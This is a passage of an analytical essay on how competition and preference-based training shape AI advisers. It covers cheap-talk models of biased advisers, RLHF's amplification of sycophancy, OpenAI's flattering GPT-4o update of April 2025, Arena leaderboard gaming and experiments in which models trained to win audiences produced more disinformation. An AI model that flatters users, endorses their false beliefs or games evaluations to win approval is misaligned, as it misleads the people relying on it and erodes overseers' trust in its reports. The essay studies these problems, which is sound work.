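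This experiment shows that a user can favor the wrong adviser even if she reasons correctly from what she believes. It doesn't show how advisers would respond to such users, because its advisers followed fixed rules. Hörner and Onuchic's result applies best where users have a little information and it is accurate.

### Other equilibria

The honest equilibrium is the best one for the user, but it isn't the only one. In another, as with Sally and her employer, the advisers talk nonsense and the user ignores them. In a third, the informed adviser says only whether the repair will cost more or less than $2,000, and the ignorant one guesses. If they disagree, the user picks the adviser whose answer matches her own estimate. She never learns the exact cost, and when e is 0.5, she picks the informed adviser about 69% of the time, compared with 79% in the honest equilibrium.

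The theory does not guarantee that people will settle on the best equilibrium. Meloso and colleagues found in an experiment that misreporting was common even when honesty could have been an equilibrium strategy. Their evaluators, unlike this user, knew the truth when they judged the reports, but the finding is still a reason for caution.

The honest equilibrium also requires the user to break ties in a particular way. When both quotes are plausible, she is equally likely to be right whichever she picks. Hörner and Onuchic see this as an advantage, since she never has to pick an answer she finds less credible. But it also means she loses nothing in the short run if she instead tosses a coin or picks the answer that sounds more familiar.

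Experience could lead her back to preferring the more extreme of two plausible answers. If the ignorant adviser began to pander, it would give moderate answers more often than the informed one, so the more extreme answer would be more likely to come from the informed adviser. But to notice this, she would have to find out afterwards which adviser had been informed, and a rater who compares chatbot answers seldom does.

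### What happens if raters favor the familiar answer

Suppose raters never learn and always pick the plausible quote closer to $2,000. With e still at 0.5, the ignorant adviser says $2,000 every time. If the repair will cost $2,300, the rater picks an honest informed adviser only when the rater's own estimate rules out $2,000, which happens 30% of the time. If the informed adviser also says $2,000, the two answers are identical and the rater picks it half the time. The informed adviser therefore does better by pandering when the true cost is within $500 of $2,000, and by being honest otherwise.

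Raters then pick the informed adviser only 62.5% of the time. They get the correct figure 37.5% of the time, compared with 79% in the honest equilibrium, because both advisers say $2,000 for half of all repairs. A rater who understood this could easily do better, because when only one adviser says $2,000, that adviser must be the ignorant one.

Milder habits do less damage. If raters toss a coin, the ignorant adviser still always says $2,000, but the informed one stays honest and they pick it 75% of the time. More generally, let t be the chance that they pick the more familiar of two plausible answers. If t is above one half, the informed adviser panders whenever the truth is closer to the middle than

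1 − 1/(2t)

When t is 60%, it panders if the true cost is within about $167 of $2,000, and raters pick it 71% of the time. The informed adviser can therefore be honest even if raters don't favor extreme answers, as long as they don't favor familiar ones.

Some evidence suggests that people do favor familiar answers. In *Verbalized Sampling*, Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025) took 6,874 pairs of AI answers that human raters had judged equally correct, and measured how predictable each answer was to a language model that had not yet been trained on people's preferences. Raters tended to find the more predictable answer more helpful. Zhang and colleagues describe this preference as a tiebreaker between equally good answers.

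They also show how training can magnify it. In their model, when several answers are equally good, training on such ratings raises each answer's original probability to a power greater than 1 and then rescales the results. With a power of 2, an answer that was three times as likely as another before training would become nine times as likely. They use this to explain why chatbots tell the same few jokes again and again.

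However, text can be predictable even when its claim is unexpected. An adviser can use ordinary words to say that a repair will cost an unusual $3,000, so raters who like familiar wording might still accept a surprising figure. The pairs also had matching scores for correctness, but this doesn't mean that raters were choosing between conflicting answers.

*RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026) warns that people forced to rate answers when they are unsure may give ratings that reflect no real preference, and that people short of time may go by superficial features. If these effects are random, undecided raters in effect toss a coin, and the informed adviser can stay honest. But if raters consistently reward some feature, such as length, advisers have a reason to supply it whether or not they know the answer.

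The paper recommends letting raters say that they are unsure. This could improve the data and, in Hörner and Onuchic's model, also remove the ignorant adviser's reason to pander. If neither adviser earned anything when both answers were plausible, the ignorant adviser could never win against an honest answer, because an honest answer is always plausible.

Other AI systems may have different habits when they do the rating. In *Is the Judge Its Twin?*, Nik Khah and Bahreini (2026) followed two families of small open models through stages of training and asked each version to choose between pairs of short stories. Training made the models' own stories more predictable but barely increased their preference for predictable stories as raters. When asked which story was better, no trained version's estimated preference for the more predictable one grew by as much as one percentage point, although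 the data can't rule out growth of about five points for the pairs that differed most.

Training made the models more sensitive to how long the stories were and which came first. If the order is random, a preference for the first answer works like a coin toss, but an adviser can exploit a preference for longer answers by writing more. These were small models judging fiction, where no answer is correct, so larger models may break ties between factual answers differently.

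## When several biased advisers together serve the user well

Many advisers care about more than being picked. A drug company that sponsors a medical chatbot wants doctors to prescribe its drugs, and a builder wants the homeowner to spend more on her cellar. In *Emergent Alignment via Competition*, Collina, Goel and colleagues (2025) ask how well a user can do when every available AI has an agenda like this.

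In their model, several AI providers each commit to a conversation rule, which fixes how their system responds to anything the user might write. Releasing a trained model is such a commitment, because retraining is slow and expensive. The systems all have the same information, and the user may have some of her own. She knows every provider's rule, talks to all the systems, updates her beliefs by Bayes' rule and takes the action that is best for her. Each provider's payoff depends on her action and on the truth. The question is how close she gets, in equilibrium, to what she would achieve with a perfectly aligned adviser, one whose payoff is the same as hers.

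### Biases that cancel

No single provider has to be close to aligned, as long as some mixture of their payoffs matches the user's. Let u(a, y) be her payoff from action a when the truth is y, and let Uᵢ(a, y) be provider i's payoff, all on a scale from 0 to 1. The condition is that there are weights wᵢ, none of them negative and adding up to 1, and a constant c, such that for every action and every truth

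w₁U₁(a, y) + … + wₖUₖ(a, y) + c is within ε of u(a, y)

Suppose the homeowner has to decide how much money to set aside for the repair, and does best if the amount, a, equals the true cost, y. Her payoff is −(a − y)², with both in hundreds of dollars. (Rescaling it to run from 0 to 1 doesn't affect the argument.) An adviser with bias b wants her to set aside b more than the cost, so its payoff is

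−(a − y − b)² = −(a − y)² + 2b(a − y) − b²

The first term is the user's payoff and the last is a constant, so only the middle term makes an adviser's interests differ from hers. If a builder has a bias of +2 and an insurer a bias of −1, weights of 1/3 and 2/3 make the middle terms cancel, and the condition holds with ε = 0.

If the second adviser is another builder, with a bias of +1, no weighting can cancel the bias, because a weighted average of +2 and +1 is never below +1. Adding more builders doesn't help. Averaging therefore can't remove a bias that all the advisers share. A tendency to please the user could be one, since the baseline chatbot in *AI Sycophancy and Decisions* was 29 percentage points more likely to raise an argument if it supported the user's initial leaning.

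The drug companies' biases can cancel out. Suppose each company's system gets the same payoff from good treatment as the doctor does, plus a bonus when she prescribes that company's drug, and the bonus is the same size for every system. Whichever drug she prescribes, exactly one system gets the bonus, so the average of the systems' payoffs differs from hers only by a constant.

Random errors can cancel too. Collina and colleagues prove that the condition will probably hold if enough providers try to match the user's payoff and their errors are independent and average zero. By their formula, with ten actions and ten possible truths, 415 providers are enough for a 95% chance that ε is at most 0.1. But real models may make similar mistakes, and errors cancel best when advisers are independent, according to *More Isn't Always Better* (2026), a review of experiments on combining advice.

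### Why some adviser gains by telling the truth

The main theorem states that in every equilibrium, the user's expected payoff is at least

U* − 2ε

where U* is her expected payoff with a perfectly aligned adviser. It applies if such an adviser could lead her to the best action given everything that she and the systems know.

To see why, suppose one provider switches to the rule that an aligned adviser would use. The user then learns her best action, whichever provider switches. In equilibrium no provider gains by switching, so the switch can't raise the weighted average of their payoffs. Apart from the constant, that average is within ε of the user's own payoff, so her equilibrium payoff is at most 2ε below what she would get with an aligned adviser.

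An example from the paper shows that the advisers have to know about each other. A judge thinks a defendant is guilty with probability 2/3. The judge gets a payoff of 2 for a correct verdict and 1 for a wrong one. A prosecutor gets 2 for convicting the guilty, 1 for convicting the innocent and nothing for an acquittal. A defense lawyer gets 2 for acquitting the innocent, 1 for acquitting the guilty and nothing for a conviction. The judge's payoff is the sum of the other two, so the condition holds exactly, apart from scale.

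Suppose each lawyer knows the truth and believes the judge hears nobody else. The prosecutor reveals nothing, because the judge would convict everyone if she learned nothing. The defense lawyer calls all the innocent defendants and half the guilty ones innocent. A defendant he calls innocent is then equally likely to be guilty or innocent, and the judge acquits in a tie. Her expected payoff is 5/3, the same as if she convicted everyone without listening, while correct verdicts would give her 2.

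This is not an equilibrium once the lawyers know about each other, because the prosecutor gets only 2/3, with half the guilty going free, and would get 4/3 by revealing the truth. But if a second prosecutor replaced the defense lawyer, there would be an equilibrium in which both stayed silent and the judge convicted everyone, since neither prosecutor could do better.

Yachbes and Tardos (2026), in *Quantifying Theoretical AI Alignment Guarantees*, work out what a user gains from a single biased adviser. The user wants to answer a list of yes-or-no questions correctly, and the adviser wants her to answer yes as often as possible. Suppose she thinks there is a 30% chance that the correct answer to a question is yes. The adviser says yes whenever the correct answer is yes, and in 3/7 of the cases when it is no. A "yes" from the adviser is then right half the time, which is just enough for her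 to follow it. She is right 70% of the time, the same as if she had always answered no. If the questions are unrelated, she gains nothing from the adviser. If they are related, she may gain, but the adviser's best strategy never closes more than half the gap between her score without advice and a perfect score.

### Users who make mistakes

Collina and colleagues also consider a user who doesn't always take the best action. In each round she honestly tells every system how good she expects each action to be. At the end she picks each action with probability proportional to exp(λ × its expected payoff), so she makes fewer mistakes when λ is larger.

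The user's guaranteed payoff is then U* − 2ε − δ, where U* is what she would get from one provider using a chosen reference rule, and δ measures how much the outcome depends on which provider switches to that rule. The paper bounds the total loss when her information and the systems' information are substitutes, which roughly means that hers adds less once she knows theirs.

This bound is very weak for conversations of realistic length. By the paper's formula, even with two actions and ε equal to zero, a conversation would need more than 10¹⁹ rounds before the bound on the loss fell below half the payoff scale. Real losses may be far smaller, but the theorem doesn't establish that.

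### Selecting one adviser by its results

In a third version, the user evaluates all the conversation rules and then uses only the one that gives her the highest expected payoff, as an employer might test several systems before signing a contract. Her payoff is again at least U* − 2ε, now without the assumption that an aligned adviser could lead her to the best action. If any provider offered the aligned rule and her current choice was worse, she would switch to that provider, so the outcome would be the same whoever offered it.

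In this model, providers want to be chosen only because it lets them influence what the user does. A provider she rejects still gains or loses from her action, whereas the advisers in Hörner and Onuchic's model care only about being chosen.

The proof depends on her choosing advice by how useful it is. Suppose instead that she chooses whichever advice feels best, and that the builder and the insurer both give her the most pleasant answer they can. If the builder switched to the truth, she would use the insurer instead and make the same decision, so the builder has no reason to switch. Both can therefore keep flattering her in equilibrium, even though their biases cancel.

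To choose advisers by how useful they are, the user needs to test them on past cases with known answers or use them long enough to find out how their advice worked.

### Testing the condition

Collina and colleagues tested whether mixtures of models match people better than single models do. In one test, the advisers were 100 differently worded prompts asking a language model to rate films as an ordinary viewer, and each film's average human rating stood in for the user's payoff. The best weighted mixture had a mean squared error about 75% lower than the best single adviser. A simple average did worse than the best single adviser, so the improvement depended on the weights. In a similar test with 1,000 moral scenarios, the error was about 52% lower, but another prompt to the same model stood in for the human. A third test compared nine language models with individual Americans' answers to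 opinion polls, and mixtures again came closer than the best single model.

The theorem limits the largest error over all actions and truths, whereas these tests measured average error and involved no competition. The researchers studied competition separately by calculating equilibria for three small games with up to six advisers. The user's payoff sometimes equaled the theoretical minimum but never fell below it, and going from one adviser to two usually raised the payoff significantly. The version for a 2026 machine learning conference, also called *Emergent Alignment via Competition*, adds that competition did not always help when the condition failed.

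Real providers may not reach an equilibrium. Yachbes and Tardos cite a proof that when several senders try to persuade one receiver, working out even one sender's best response is NP-hard, which means no known method is fast in every case.

### Many users with different aims

*Personalization Aids Pluralistic Alignment Under Competition* (Collina, Goel and colleagues, 2026) extends the model to many users. If providers can use a different conversation rule for each user and a similar condition holds, then in every equilibrium each user does nearly as well as they would with an aligned adviser that has only the information all the providers share.

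If each provider has to offer all users the same model, the same condition may not protect any of them. In the paper's example, two users want to know a fact and will play safe if they don't learn it. One provider would like the first user to learn it, but cares more that the second plays safe. The other provider has the same preferences with the users swapped. Anything either provider reveals reaches both users, so there is an equilibrium in which neither reveals anything.

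Personalization looks worse in Mullainathan and Shleifer's model because it would let a chatbot cater to each user's beliefs. Here, users want useful advice and can recognize it, so a provider that tailors its answers has to compete on usefulness. The condition may also fit some users better than others. In the polling data, mixtures of models matched very conservative Americans less well than any other ideological group.

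### Advisers who can't commit

In the repair example, the homeowner doesn't need a second adviser if the builder can commit to a rule for what he tells her. If she knows his rule, she corrects for his bias, so he can't change the amount she sets aside on average. Being vague would make her errors larger, which he dislikes as much as she does. Even a lone builder with a bias of +2 would therefore commit to revealing the true cost. Two builders with biases of +2 and +1 fail the weighted-combination condition but could still serve her well, so the condition is sufficient but not necessary.

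Without commitment, shared biases do more harm. Krishna and Morgan (1999), in *A Model of Expertise*, study two experts who know the truth and speak in turn, with payoffs like those in the repair example. The cellar example can illustrate their results, with every cost from $1,000 to $3,000 equally likely. A positive bias means the adviser wants her to set aside too much.

| Whom the homeowner consults | Her typical error in the best equilibrium |
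|---|---|
| Nobody | $580 |
| A builder with a bias of +$50 | $180 |
| A builder with a bias of +$220 | $360 |
| Both of these builders, when both influence her | $310 |
| An insurer with a bias of −$100 | $250 |
| A builder with a bias of +$200 | $350 |
| This insurer, then this builder | $50 or less |

Listening to both of the first two builders is worse than listening to the less biased one alone. If the first builder exaggerates slightly, the second doesn't want to correct him. Krishna and Morgan prove that adding another expert who is biased in the same direction, and at least as strongly, never helps, at least in equilibria where she never sets aside less when the true cost is higher.

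Opposing biases help because each adviser can punish the other. Suppose the insurer names a figure first, and the homeowner lets the builder overrule it only with a figure at least $400 higher. If the insurer tells the truth, overruling it would leave her budget at least $400 too high. The builder wants it $200 too high, so overruling is no better for him than accepting the truth. If the insurer names a lower figure, the builder gains by overruling it, and she sets aside far more than the insurer wanted. The insurer therefore tells the truth when the cost is $2,600 or less. Above that, the builder would have to name a figure over $3,000, which is impossible, so she learns only that the cost is between $2,600 and $3,000.

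However, if both biases are at least half the range of possible costs ($1,000 here), the experts reveal nothing. But if the biases are opposed, *A model of expertise* (2001), the published version, finds that a longer debate with rebuttals can bring out the whole truth.

Battaglini (2002), in *Multiple Referrals and Multidimensional Cheap Talk*, shows that two advisers can generally reveal everything they know, however large their biases, if the user has to choose more than one quantity. Suppose the homeowner has to choose a budget and a start date. The builder wants a larger budget but agrees with her about the date, while the insurer wants a later date but agrees with her about the budget. She can use the builder's advice only for the date and the insurer's only for the budget. Neither can shift the choice it is biased about, so neither has a reason to lie. Ambrus and Takahashi (2008) note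 that Battaglini's result is for quantities that can take any value, whereas real budgets and dates have limits.

The biases in this example don't cancel, because no weighted average removes both the pull toward a larger budget and the pull toward a later date. When advisers have quadratic payoffs and report at the same time, Battaglini (1999) requires only that their biases not lie along the same line. Two advisers that want to please the user in the same way would also fail this condition.

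## How users' choices become a training signal

AI advisers from rival companies may share a bias toward pleasing users because their developers train them on the same kind of data, people's choices between answers. A rater compares two answers and picks one. The developer uses many such choices to build a reward model, a second AI model that predicts how much raters will like an answer, and then trains the chatbot to write answers that the reward model scores highly. Researchers call this reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Once the developer releases the new version, people's reactions to it supply data for the next one.

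### From choices to scores

Suppose a rater suspects that a leaking pipe is making his cellar damp, and he compares two answers about the cause. One wrongly blames the pipe, and the other correctly blames groundwater. He gives an answer 1 point for agreeing with him and takes off 2 points if he notices an error. The correct answer scores 0. The wrong answer scores −1 if he notices the error and 1 if he doesn't. The correct answer therefore wins more than half the time only if he notices errors more than half the time.

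A harsher penalty wouldn't change this. If he took off 20 points for an error, the agreeing answer would sometimes lose by more but wouldn't lose more often, and a preference comparison records only which answer won.

Developers commonly turn these results into scores with the Bradley-Terry model, a formula from 1952. It gives each answer a reward, r, such that

P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + exp(r(B) − r(A)))

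If the rater notices 40% of errors, the agreeing answer wins 60% of the time. Its reward must then exceed the honest answer's by ln(0.6/0.4), or about 0.41. The reward model learns to estimate such rewards from the text of the query and answer, so it can also score answers nobody has rated.

A reward model can learn to reward agreement even when raters are careful. Suppose raters notice 80% of errors, and their own suspicions are right 70% of the time. When a suspicion is right, the answer that agrees with it is correct and always wins. When a suspicion is wrong, the agreeing answer wins only the 20% of the time that raters miss the error. The agreeing answer therefore wins 76% of the time overall, and a reward model that could recognize agreement but not errors would learn to favor it. Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026) raise this possibility in *From Preference Data to Personalization*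 for datasets in which many of the users' claims are correct.

### Why stronger training enlarges a small bias

Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, analyze the next step, in which the developer trains the chatbot to earn more reward without straying too far from its original behavior. In the ideal case, the trained chatbot gives each answer with a probability proportional to

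original probability × exp(β × reward)

where β measures how strongly the training favors reward. In the cellar example, each unit of β multiplies the odds of the agreeing answer by 1.5. If the chatbot originally agreed with the user's mistake 20% of the time, it would do so 27% of the time when β is 1, 65% when β is 5 and 94% when β is 10. The raters preferred agreement by only 60 to 40.

The same pressure can also make a chatbot more honest. If raters noticed 60% of errors instead of 40%, training with β at 5 would cut the rate of agreement from 20% to 3%.

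Developers can also use a reward model without further training, by having the chatbot write several answers and keeping the one with the highest reward. If 20% of the chatbot's answers agreed with the user and only agreement raised the reward, keeping the best of four answers would raise the rate of agreement to 59%, and keeping the best of 16 would raise it to 97%, however small the difference in reward between answers that agreed and those that didn't.

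The average reward for agreeing can be a poor guide to what strong training will do. Suppose one in ten agreeing answers contains an error so obvious that raters reject it 99 times out of 100, while the other nine beat the honest answer 60% of the time. On average, agreeing earns slightly less than honesty. But when β is 5, training nearly eliminates the answers with obvious errors and makes the other agreeing answers more common, so the share of all answers that agree with the user rises from 20% to 63%.

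Training changes little if the chatbot almost never accepted the user's mistake beforehand. If it did so once in 1,000 conversations, a β of 5 would still leave the rate below 1%. A model that strongly favors the correct answer is therefore partly protected from biased raters.

Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia tested whether real reward models favor answers that agree with users' mistakes. They used factual questions on which a user had suggested a wrong answer or challenged the chatbot's answer. For each question they generated 64 answers that accepted the user's mistake and 64 that corrected it. Publicly available reward models gave the agreeing answers a higher average score on roughly 30% to 40% of the questions. Keeping the highest-scoring of several answers made agreement more common on those questions and rarer on the rest.

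A proposed fix is to subtract a penalty from the reward whenever an answer endorses a false claim. In the cellar example, a penalty of 0.41 would cancel the bias exactly. The developer would need to detect such endorsements reliably during training, which is difficult when an answer agrees only by implication or omission.

### What raters reward

The best-known evidence that raters favor agreement comes from Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*. They took 15,000 comparisons that Anthropic had collected to make its models more helpful, and had GPT-4 label how the two answers in each pair differed on 23 features, such as truthfulness and assertiveness. They then estimated how much each feature affected the raters' choices. Matching the user's beliefs and preferences was consistently among the most predictive features, though not always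 the top one. Raters also favored truthful answers. No single feature changed an answer's chance of being chosen by more than about 6 percentage points.

Sharma and colleagues next used 266 common misconceptions to test the reward model from Anthropic's training of Claude 2. For each misconception, they chose a persuasive answer endorsing it from 4,096 attempts. The model scored these answers above a bare correction 95% of the time. A correction that explained why the user was wrong usually scored higher than the persuasive answer, but on the hardest misconceptions it still scored lower 45% of the time. Human raters who couldn't look anything up also chose the truthful answer less reliably as the misconceptions got harder. This is consistent with the cellar example, where the honest answer wins only when the rater notices the error.

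Optimizing for this reward model had mixed effects on sycophancy. Some forms increased during Claude 2's training, but using the reward model to pick the best of several answers made a related model less likely to repeat users' mistakes. Claude 2 was already sycophantic before this stage of training, so raters' choices can't be the only cause.

More recently, Bhattacharjee and colleagues, most of them at Meta, studied whether raters favor agreement when it is unwarranted. They graded answers in three sets of comparisons on a seven-step scale, from strongly challenging the user to explicitly endorsing her claim, and recorded whether each claim was valid. The table shows, in percentage points, how often raters preferred the more agreeable answer minus how often they preferred the less agreeable one.

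| Source of the comparisons | All claims | Valid factual claims | Contested moral or personal claims | Invalid moral or personal claims |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF (Anthropic's paid raters) | +10.6 | +14.5 | +14.7 | +3.4 |
| Chatbot Arena (visitors to the ranking site) | +8.6 | +14.2 | +19.6 | +23.4 |
| Community Alignment (raters in five countries) | +1.5 | +4.1 | +3.3 | −2.3 |

The first row covers the dataset that Sharma and colleagues drew on. Its raters preferred agreeable answers, but more strongly when the user's factual claim was valid than when their moral claim was invalid. This weakens the idea that raters simply like flattery. Visitors to Chatbot Arena, the ranking site now called Arena, look more like the rater in the cellar example, because they favored agreement most when the user's moral claim was invalid.

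One possible reason is that Arena's visitors vote on answers to their own questions. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia conjecture that the bias is strongest when the same person writes the question and rates the answers, because that person may hold the mistaken belief. The table isn't enough to confirm this, because the three groups also differed in what they asked and in how researchers instructed them.

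Collecting more opinions on each answer won't necessarily correct for bias. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (2026) points out that raters who work under the same conditions may become biased in the same direction, in which case checking whether they agree won't reveal the bias.

Replacing human raters with AI models can bring the bias back. Bhattacharjee and colleagues asked Claude to write instructions for judging answers by values such as supportiveness and social harmony. The request didn't mention agreement, but the instructions for social harmony rewarded answers that avoid corrections "even when the user is factually wrong". The researchers then trained versions of a small model, Llama 3.2 3B, on judgments that favored one of 20 such values or its opposite. After 10 training steps, the versions trained to favor the values agreed inappropriately 0.34 percentage points more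 often than those trained on the opposites. After 1,000 steps, the difference was 2.95 points. The experiment shows that training on such values can make a model more sycophantic, but not how common this is, because the researchers picked values likely to have that effect. Values picked at random moved agreement in either direction.

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

On April 24 and 25, 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, a model in ChatGPT, which 500 million people used each week. The new version flattered users, validated their doubts, fueled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. By Sunday, April 27, OpenAI had concluded that something was wrong. It changed the model's standing instructions that night, and on Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about a day.

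The update combined several changes that had each looked beneficial on their own, including a new reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes that together the changes weakened its primary reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

Suppose the primary training signal gives the honest answer an advantage of 0.2, while user ratings give the answer that agrees with the user an advantage of 0.41. If user ratings were added with a small weight, the honest answer would still be ahead. But once they had about half the weight of the primary signal, training would start to increase agreement.

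OpenAI's tests before the release didn't catch the problem. Its standard evaluations generally looked good, and the small group of users who tried the update seemed to like it. Some expert testers said the model felt "slightly off", but the release process didn't include a test for sycophancy, and OpenAI went ahead because users had reacted well. Those reactions were a weak check on the new reward signal, since both measured whether users approved of an answer at the time. Users can approve of an answer that isn't what they would say they want from an adviser.

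In its first account of the problem, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI blamed too much focus on short-term feedback and planned to give much more weight to long-term satisfaction. That change should help most when users later find out whether the advice was right.

In its fuller account, published on May 2, OpenAI also announced changes to its release process. It would test models for sycophancy before release, give expert testers' impressions more weight, and block a release over problems with a model's behavior even if users liked the model in tests. It also planned to let some users try new versions early and comment on them.

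OpenAI called its explanation an early assessment. Because it released several changes at once, the episode doesn't show how much the thumbs-up data contributed. OpenAI also said that ChatGPT's memory of past conversations sometimes made sycophancy worse, though it had no evidence of a broad effect. Bhattacharjee and colleagues later tested 14 models with something similar to memory, a one-paragraph profile of the user placed just before her message. The profile raised inappropriate agreement by about 7 percentage points on average, with increases ranging from 0.3 points for Claude 4.6 Opus to 21.4 for GPT-4o Mini.

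In *Complacent, Not Sycophantic*, Germani and Spitale (2026) prefer to call sycophantic models "complacent", because a model has no motive to flatter and the responsibility lies with the people who choose its rewards.

### Choosing models by public ranking

Arena also uses the Bradley-Terry model, but to score whole chatbots instead of single answers. On its scale, a chatbot with a 100-point lead over another should win about 64% of the votes between them.

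A developer can use these votes to decide which version of a chatbot to release. Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025), in *The Leaderboard Illusion*, found that Arena let some developers test many versions privately and publish only the score of the one they chose. They counted 27 private versions from Meta in the month before it released Llama 4. Several of the researchers worked at Cohere, which has its own models on the leaderboard.

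Part of the advantage is luck. Every score depends on a limited number of votes, so the highest of several scores tends to overstate how good that version is. When Singh and colleagues submitted the same model twice under different names, it scored 1,052 and 1,069, with four other models in between. Arena replied that the two scores were consistent because their margins of error overlapped. That is true, but a developer that can choose to publish only the higher score still benefits.

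Singh and colleagues disagree with Arena about how many points testing several versions adds. They report two gains from their simulation, about 100 points from testing 10 versions and about 50 from testing 20. Arena objected that they had chosen the spread between versions arbitrarily. It put the gain at about 11 points after 50 tests and 3,000 votes, and said the gain would disappear as new votes came in.

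Testing 27 versions of a model and releasing the most popular one works like having a chatbot write 27 answers and keeping the one with the highest reward. It favors whatever voters like, even if the developer never trains on the votes. New votes remove the luck from the winning version's score, but not any real advantage it has in appealing to voters. According to the technology news site The Decoder, Arena called helping models optimize for millions of people's preferences "a positive thing".

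In April 2025, Meta announced that an "experimental chat version" of its Llama 4 Maverick model had scored 1,417 on the leaderboard, but it released a different version for download. In a statement quoted by Willison (2025), the site said Meta should have made it clearer that the experimental version was "a customized model to optimize for human preference". The standard version ranked 32nd on April 12, according to The Decoder's *Meta's Llama 4 models show promise on standard tests* (2025), which added that the differences in score between models were often marginal. The site's rules did not specifically forbid customized versions, according to heise online's *Meta cheats on Llama 4 benchmark*.

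The rules in Arena's *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation*, last updated in April 2026, still let developers test several private versions of a model. But a model's score now stays preliminary until the model receives enough votes after its public release. A developer that launches a model on Arena first must also confirm in writing that it will release the identical model to the public.

Developers can also train on the conversations that Arena shares with them. Singh and colleagues trained three versions of a small model on different amounts of Arena data and tested them on ArenaHard, a set of 500 difficult questions from the site. The version trained without Arena data beat a rival model 23.5% of the time, and the version trained on 70% Arena data beat it 49.9% of the time. The gain didn't carry over to MMLU, a broad test of academic knowledge, where scores slipped from 66.5% to 65.9%.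 Arena objected that an AI judge had picked the winners on ArenaHard, so the experiment doesn't show that human voters would have preferred the model trained on Arena data.

### Pleasing voters and agreeing with them

A chatbot can be tuned to please voters without agreeing with their beliefs. Much of what voters like is presentation, as Li, Angelopoulos and Chiang, in *Disentangling style and substance in Chatbot Arena*, found when they added style to the Bradley-Terry formula:

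P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(difference in model scores + c × difference in style)))

For length, the difference in style is the gap between the two answers' lengths, divided by their combined length, so a 600-word answer has an advantage of 0.2 over a 400-word one. Estimating c from the votes shows how much length helps, and the model scores then exclude that effect. Li and colleagues made the same adjustment for headings, bold type and lists, but length had the largest effect. After the adjustment, GPT-4o-mini fell below most of the leading models of the time and Claude 3.5 Sonnet rose substantially.

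Arena later added emoji and tone to the style features it adjusts for. Very positive answers beat neutral ones 64% of the time, and Llama 4's experimental version dropped in the ranking after the adjustment. Even very negative answers beat neutral ones 54% of the time, perhaps because some visitors ask chatbots to make fun of them. These are correlations, so some of the apparent preference for style may be a preference for quality. A long answer, for instance, may win because it explains more.

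An answer can be cheerful and still correct the homeowner's mistake about the pipe, so the results on style and tone don't show that voters reward agreement with their beliefs. Bhattacharjee and colleagues provide better evidence of this. They found that voters on Arena preferred agreeable answers by 23.4 points when users' moral claims were invalid. But because this finding is about voters' preferences, it doesn't show that Llama 4's experimental version, or any other highly ranked model, won its votes by endorsing false beliefs.

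Adjusting the ranking for agreement would be harder than adjusting it for length. A program can count words without knowing the right answer, but it would need the right answer to tell whether agreeing with the user was a mistake. A blanket adjustment would penalize models even for agreeing with users who were right.

### Learning only from the users who chose you

When several advisers compete, users' choices also determine which adviser learns from which users. Ginart, Zhang and colleagues (2021) studied this with simple prediction programs in *Competing AI*. In each round, a new user picks one program, and only that program receives her data, including the correct answer for her case. Users don't know the answer in advance, but they may have some idea of which programs to trust. A program that is right about a user is exp(α) times as likely to be picked as one that is wrong, so a higher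 α means better-informed users.

All the programs began with small random samples of data, which made each slightly better at some cases than at others. When α was high, these differences grew. A program that did well with one group of users attracted more of them, learned more about them and then attracted even more. In one experiment, four programs had to recognize five hand postures. Each came to specialize in one or two postures and did poorly on the rest. In another, which used census data on income, one program became better at predictions for men and another at predictions for women.

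Specialization made each program less accurate for the whole population than if it had learned from a random sample of users. Users could still benefit, because they tended to pick a program that suited them. In one case, users received the most accurate predictions when 16 programs competed. With more programs, each had too little data to learn from.

Something similar could happen to chatbots even if nobody wanted agreement. If homeowners who suspect pipes mostly use one chatbot and those who suspect groundwater use another, each developer will get most of its feedback from people who suspect the same cause, and will learn little about how its advice serves the others. The effect should be weaker than in the experiments, because developers also pay outside raters. But chatbots are at a disadvantage in the feedback they get from users, which often shows only whether the user liked the answer,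 whereas Ginart and colleagues' programs receive the correct answer from every user who picks them.

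## What models do when they are trained or told to win

When a deployed chatbot gets worse, its developer has often changed several things at once, as OpenAI had with GPT-4o. Experiments can isolate the effect of rewarding a model for being chosen. Researchers have trained some models on an audience's choices and told others to beat a rival or to steer a user toward a particular action.

### Training on an audience's choices

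In *Moloch's Bargain*, El and Zou (2025) trained two small open models of about 8 billion parameters each, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B. The models wrote sales pitches for electronics, campaign statements for congressional candidates and social media posts about news articles. El and Zou prompted them to win customers, votes or likes while staying faithful to the product description, biography or article.

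GPT-4o-mini played an audience of 20 personas, including Dorothy from *The Wizard of Oz*. Each persona read two messages from the model being trained, wrote down its thoughts and picked one message. The first training method, rejection fine-tuning, taught the model to imitate the message most personas picked. The second, text feedback, also taught it to predict the personas' thoughts. Each model was trained on 1,024 items per task and tested on 1,024 new ones.

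In the test, the personas chose between messages from the trained and untrained versions of each model, and GPT-4o checked the messages for five kinds of harm. The table gives the results for text feedback, which on average produced more wins than rejection fine-tuning. A win rate of 50% would mean training made no difference.

| Task and harm | Qwen's win rate | Messages with the harm, before and after | Llama's win rate | Messages with the harm, before and after |
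|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sales: misrepresentation | 50.5% | 0.91%, 1.27% | 55.9% | 2.28%, 2.60% |
| Elections: disinformation | 53.0% | 5.70%, 7.23% | 54.9% | 5.08%, 6.41% |
| Elections: populist language | 53.0% | 26.69%, 29.87% | 54.9% | 23.02%, 24.97% |
| Social media: disinformation | 57.5% | 1.66%, 4.79% | 52.4% | 7.78%, 5.53% |
| Social media: unsafe encouragement | 57.5% | 1.60%, 1.86% | 52.4% | 0.98%, 1.37% |

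The largest relative increase was in Qwen's disinformation on social media, which nearly tripled, from about 17 posts in 1,024 to about 49. One of the new posts put the death toll of a bombing at 80, when the article said at least 78. Llama's disinformation on the same task fell, although it stayed above Qwen's. Across both models and both methods, El and Zou report an average rise of 71% in social media disinformation, but the average absolute rise was only about half a percentage point. The two averages differ so much because averaging relative changes gives a rise from Qwen's low starting rate more weight than a fall from Llama's high one.

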